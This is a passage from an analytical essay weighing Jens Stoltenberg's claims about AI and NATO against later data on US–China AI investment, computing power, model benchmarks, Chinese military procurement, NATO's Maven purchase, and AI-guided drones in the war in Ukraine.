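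Stoltenberg answered that strong defences prevent wars. At Keio he said that NATO's defences were "not to provoke a conflict with Russia", and in 2019 he had said of missiles that "we do not want a new arms race". The order of events partly supports him on AI. By his account, China announced its aim of leading the world in AI before NATO had an AI strategy, and before NATO's leaders had mentioned China in a summit declaration. NATO cannot have provoked that ambition, although American military programmes may have encouraged it. Russia was already using force against its neighbours, and gentler language about AI seems unlikely to have reassured it.

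Stoltenberg's promises about AI were less specific than his promises about missiles. When Russia deployed new intermediate-range missiles, he said NATO would not do the same and had no intention of putting land-based nuclear missiles in Europe. An opponent could see whether NATO kept that promise. On AI, he promised that members would act responsibly but named no kind of weapon that they would do without. His aims of keeping ahead and seeking limits were in tension, and he gave much more detail about keeping ahead. That does not show that NATO should have stopped investing.

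### What came of the proposal

By late 2026 NATO had no agreed rules with China on military AI. The United States and China held their own talks on guardrails for AI that year, without NATO, and these came closest to what Stoltenberg had suggested.

His successor, the former Dutch prime minister Mark Rutte, also spoke of a race, warning in December 2024 that "Russia and China are racing ahead", as quoted in Ukrinform's *To prevent war, NATO must embrace wartime mindset*. But in a message to NATO's arms control conference in Berlin in March 2026, he treated AI mainly as a tool for arms control. According to NATO, he said it could improve transparency, strengthen "verification and compliance", and help NATO to deter and defend. For example, a program could search satellite images for new missile silos. This is more practical than counting algorithms, but it would help to police agreements on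 other weapons, not limit AI itself. Rutte did not repeat the suggestion of talks with China about AI.

Norway also took up the control of AI in 2026, though not through Stoltenberg, who was by then its finance minister. On 21 September Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, published an appeal to keep the most advanced AI models under human control. Twenty-two leaders from 20 countries had joined by then, according to the Office of the President of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). The leaders asked companies to accept compulsory testing and independent audits, and governments to agree common standards and report serious incidents jointly. Stubb also wanted international bodies that could set standards, monitor compliance and call states together when AI systems reached certain levels of ability. The appeal covered advanced models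 in general, whereas Stoltenberg's proposal had concerned weapons. The leaders of the United States, China and Russia had not joined when it was published.

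## How his claims compare with data and with the war in Ukraine

### Investment in AI

China invests heavily in AI, as Stoltenberg said, but the United States invests far more. Private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI companies in 2025 and $12.4 billion into Chinese ones, according to the *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field by Stanford University's HAI institute. European companies together received $20.9 billion, but China still ranked second among individual countries, with about twice Britain's total.

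From 2013 to 2024, American companies received about $471 billion in AI investment and Chinese companies about $119 billion, a ratio of four to one. In 2025 the ratio was 23 to one, mainly because American investment grew by 160% in a single year. The gap was therefore smaller when Stoltenberg said in 2020 that China led investment in "parts" of AI, though the United States was ahead overall for the 2013–2024 period.

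Private investment is an incomplete measure. Stanford HAI took its figures from Quid, whose database records deals such as venture capital funding. These figures leave out what established companies spend from their own revenue. They also leave out government money, which matters more in China. Chinese government "guidance funds", which invest both for profit and to serve state priorities, put an estimated $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023.

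Even so, state money probably does not close the gap. The guidance funds' spending averages about $7.7 billion a year over those 24 years. Adding that to China's private total for 2025 gives about $20 billion, one-fourteenth of the American figure. This estimate is likely too low, because the funds probably spent more in later years. China also announced a $138 billion state fund for AI and other technologies in March 2025, but even if it spent all of that on AI in one year, the amount would be only about half of America's private total.

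Spending is also a poor guide to military strength. The US government signed $810 million of AI contracts and similar agreements in 2024, and the Defense Department accounted for 74% of that, or about $600 million, according to Stanford HAI. The Defense Department figure probably excludes AI bought as part of an aircraft or missile. Private investors put about $110 billion into American AI companies in the same year, but much of it paid for civilian products such as chatbots. Prices also differ between countries. For example, an engineer earns less in Chengdu than in San Francisco.

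### Computing power and models

Computing power is harder to hide in company accounts than money is, and it limits how large a model a country can train and how many people can use it. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *Geopolitics of AI* that 72% of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States since 2022, and about 10% in China. It based the estimates on customs records and included chips that China makes itself. In an earlier count of large AI chip clusters by location, it found 15% of their performance in China as of May 2025, with Germany and France playing "marginal roles".

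| Measure | United States | China | Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private AI investment, 2025 | $285.9 billion | $12.4 billion | $20.9 billion |
| Private investment in generative AI, 2025 | $163.6 billion | $1.5 billion | $3.2 billion |
| Government AI spending, 2013–24 | $20.4 billion | No comparable figure | $3.7 billion (contracts only) |
| AI computing power acquired since 2022 | 72% of world total | About 10% | Part of the remaining 18% |
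| Performance of AI clusters, May 2025 | About 75% of world total | 15% | Part of the remaining 10% |

The Chinese figures are uncertain. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its data on Chinese clusters as lower bounds because China discloses little about them. In *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, Epoch AI put Chinese companies' share of the world's AI computing power at just over 5% at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. By its median estimate, smugglers had brought in chips equivalent to 660,000 Nvidia H100s by then, roughly a third of China's total. That estimate omits the computing power that Chinese customers rent abroad, which is generally legal. None of these corrections would give China as much computing power as the United States.

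The gap between the best American and Chinese models is much smaller. From 2023 to at least late 2025, American companies built every model at the top of Epoch AI's index of test results. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with the lag ranging from four to 14 months.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, reached a similar figure. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese model, on nine sets of tasks in fields such as mathematics, programming and science. It then used a statistical method from school testing, which treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question. A model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

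1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)),

so it has an even chance when the two are equal. Fitting this formula to all the results gives each model one ability score. DeepSeek's model scored about the same as an American model released eight months earlier.

DeepSeek's own results implied a lag of only two months. The choice of tests explains much of the difference. On a public science test, DeepSeek's model scored 90% and the best American model 96%. On a programming test that CAISI had kept private, the scores were 44% and 78%. Developers can prepare a model for public tests, deliberately or not, so the private test is probably the better guide.

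Newer Chinese models have done somewhat better. In *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI judged a Chinese model from June 2026 to be about as capable as an American one from the previous December. A month later, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which outranked a recent American flagship model on a public leaderboard. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that America's lead might have collapsed. British and American government testers then found Kimi K3 "significantly below" the leading models at cyber tasks.

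Several of these sources have an interest in the answer. CAISI is part of the US government, though it committed to its tests before seeing DeepSeek's results. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), which put the gap at around 3%, appeared in China Daily, a state-run newspaper. That figure is close to the 2.7% American lead that Lynch (2026) reported for March of that year in *Inside the AI Index*. But a small gap in scores can still reflect a lag of several months, especially when the best models all get nearly full marks.

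In these figures, the United States holds almost all of the West's advantage in money and computing power, and Europe is much closer to China than to the United States in private investment. The NATO lead in AI that Stoltenberg described was therefore mostly an American lead that the other members hoped to share.

### Surveillance and its export

Stoltenberg's claim about surveillance has stronger academic support than he cited. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman compared Chinese government contracts for facial recognition with records of local protests. Local authorities bought more of the technology after unrest, and places that had bought more of it later had less unrest. Police might buy cameras where they expect trouble, so to separate cause from effect, the economists used changes in the weather, which affect whether people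 protest.

They also found that the companies that won these contracts went on to produce more software, for both commercial customers and the government, and were more likely to export. In a separate study, *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (2023), Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman traced part of this effect to data. Companies whose police contracts gave them access to more surveillance video later developed more commercial products than those with access to less.

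This partly explains how watching citizens can lead to technological strength, a step missing from Stoltenberg's argument. Police work gives a company data and income that it can use to improve its other products. But the economists measured commercial software, not weapons.

*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), by the same four economists, found that China was more likely than other countries to export facial recognition. Autocracies and weak democracies were especially likely to buy it from China, most of all in years of unrest, and their purchases of American AI showed no such pattern. This is good evidence that Chinese surveillance matters beyond China's borders, but weaker evidence that China is spreading its political system, because a government that already wants to suppress protests may buy from the cheapest supplier. Trade deals also do not show how buyers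 used the cameras.

China is not the only country involved in AI surveillance. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), a paper on how AI systems enable authoritarianism, cites work on the spread of facial recognition through Russia's subways. If Chinese firms stopped exporting these systems, determined governments could find other suppliers or build their own. The Chinese exports mainly harm people living under the governments that buy them.

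### AI in China's armed forces

Stoltenberg did not name any specific weapons when he said that China was building AI into its arms. Researchers at CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, have since found much of the missing detail in the Chinese military's purchasing documents.

*Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) examined 2,857 AI-related contract awards from 2023 and 2024. State defence companies and long-established research institutions were still among the top suppliers. But almost three-quarters of the 338 suppliers examined closely reported no state ownership, and these firms won 764 contracts, more than either of the other groups of suppliers. Two-thirds of them had started after 2010. This supports Stoltenberg's belief that commercial strength in AI can become military strength. An earlier CSET study of 273 suppliers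 found a similar pattern, and also found that many of the private firms had received money, staff or equipment from the state.

CSET also examined thousands of requests for bids from the Chinese military. These covered uncrewed combat vehicles, ship tracking and finding targets on land, at sea and in space, according to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*. Other requests concerned drone swarms and tools for making deepfakes.

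Requests and contracts show what an army wants and what it has agreed to buy, but not whether the product works or whether soldiers can use it under fire. China can also keep its most sensitive purchases out of public documents, which would make its programme look smaller than it is. CSET also takes positions on policy, and it drew on the same research in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (2026).

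The Pentagon has a more obvious interest, because a stronger China helps it justify its budget. Its annual reports to Congress have described a Chinese concept called "multi-domain precision warfare", in which commanders would use AI and large amounts of data to find and strike weak points in an opponent's forces. The concept is more an ambition than a tested ability. Chinese officers also have doubts. CSET's earlier supplier study noted weaknesses in the Chinese military's information networks, which any such system would depend on.

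China is clearly trying to put AI into weapons, and is paying companies to do it. It is much harder to establish whether NATO's military lead is shrinking, because nobody outside the two sides' armed forces can test their systems against each other. China's lag in general-purpose models is a poor measure of that lead. A drone that follows a truck needs a small, reliable program that runs on a cheap chip, and a country can build one without having the best general-purpose model.

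### What NATO has adopted

NATO itself moved faster after Stoltenberg left. On 25 March 2025 it completed the purchase of the Maven Smart System from the American company Palantir, as its procurement agency announced in *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025). The software combines data from sources such as satellites and drones, and helps commanders identify targets and plan operations. NATO's Joint Warfare Centre (2025), which began training its staff on the system that August, called it the alliance's first AI-enabled system for commanding forces in war.

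An official at NATO's military headquarters told the defence publication Janes that the purchase of Maven took six months, making it one of the quickest in the alliance's history, and that nine member countries were already using the system. NATO bought it from a large established supplier without a competition. Stoltenberg had launched start-up programmes to widen the range of suppliers, but this purchase, the alliance's biggest visible step in military AI, did not come through them.

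Maven could help with interoperability, since headquarters that use the same system can share one picture of the battlefield. It also makes them more dependent on one American company. NATO officials and Palantir both have reason to praise the purchase, so more cautious comments deserve attention. British Vice Admiral Morley told Janes that "we are at the foothills of understanding what it can do for us". By then NATO had installed the system at its military headquarters in Belgium and at a command in the Netherlands. Installing the software counts as adoption, but it doesn't show that NATO would win a battle faster with it.

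### Did the edge deter Russia?

A technological edge deters only if the opponent expects someone to use it. Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022 although NATO had better technology, but Ukraine was not a member and NATO had never promised to fight for it. President Joe Biden had also said publicly in December 2021 that sending American troops there was not on the table. Russia's leaders therefore had little reason to expect NATO to use its best aircraft and missiles against their army.

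Stoltenberg's supporters can point out that no NATO member has been invaded. But nuclear weapons alone could explain this, or Russia may not have wanted to attack or, since 2022, may have lacked the troops.

Suppose that a decade of peace had a 95% chance if NATO's technology deterred Russia, and a 90% chance if it made no difference. These numbers are invented. Someone who initially thought the two explanations equally likely, and then saw ten years of peace, should raise their belief in the first from 50% to only about 51%, because peace was likely under both.

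The Baltic states offer a slightly better test. They joined NATO in 2004, but the alliance stationed no multinational battlegroups there until 2017. Russia did not attack them in those 13 years, although NATO had few forces there to stop it. This is evidence against the idea that denial by advanced local forces was necessary at the time.

Deterrence can also prevent one kind of attack but not another. In September 2025, about 20 Russian drones entered Polish airspace, and NATO aircraft shot some of them down. Russia denied that it had meant to target Poland. If Russia was testing the alliance, NATO's advantages did not prevent that, though they may have helped prevent a much more serious attack.

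### AI on the battlefield in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine shows how much AI helps once fighting has begun, but not whether it deters an attack. Much of the effort to use AI has gone into drones. A pilot normally steers a small attack drone by radio, watching through its camera, and the other side tries to jam the signal. With AI guidance, the pilot can choose a target and let software follow it for the last part of the flight, so the drone may still hit after losing contact.

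Battlefield AI was still at an early stage in June 2025. *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025), from the Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, described a race in which both armies wanted drones that needed fewer operators and could get past jamming. The technology then spread quickly. According to the newsletter Trench Art, Ukrainian forces began using AI guidance on a large scale in short-range drones during 2025 and in longer-range ones in 2026.

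An analyst told France 24 that the Hornet, one of the longer-range drones, can select a target by itself. The broadcaster examined 13 videos of strikes and placed nine of them more than 80 kilometres behind the front, in a report that Modern Ghana republished as *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys*. Ukrainian units had posted the videos and had little reason to post their misses, so the sample shows that such strikes are possible but not how often they succeed.

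Russia has not been far behind. Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* reports that both sides now have drones that can lock on to a target and pursue it. It is hard to say exactly how long each side took to copy the other's AI, but drones steered through a fibre-optic cable, which jamming cannot affect, give some idea. Russia began using them in 2024, and Ukraine was fielding its own within about a year. An advantage that lasts for months can win ground, but a defender cannot rely on it for years.

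The analysts quoted by France 24 and Euromaidan Press both work for the Institute for the Study of War, so these accounts are less independent than they look. Two broader studies draw on other material. The French research institute Ifri (2026) interviewed soldiers, commanders and developers in the field, with help from Ukrainian military bodies. Ukraine's forces have an interest in presenting their methods favourably, partly because they want allies to pay for them. In *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a paper for the Australian Army, Molloy concluded that uncrewed systems had become an important source of advantage for Ukraine over Russia.

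The number of weapons still matters a great deal. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of RUSI, a British defence think tank, reported in February 2025 that 60 to 80% of Ukraine's small attack drones failed to reach their targets. Even so, small drones accounted for 60 to 70% of the Russian equipment that Ukraine damaged or destroyed, because Ukraine used so many of them.

If 30% of drones reach their targets, an army needs 1,000 drones to score 300 hits. Software that doubles the rate to 60% cuts that to 500. This is a large gain, but an opponent with the old software can match it by building twice as many drones. Once that opponent copies the software, it will score more hits because it builds more drones.

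Drones have not replaced artillery. Ukraine had some of the world's most experienced drone units but was badly short of shells when it lost the town of Avdiivka in February 2024.
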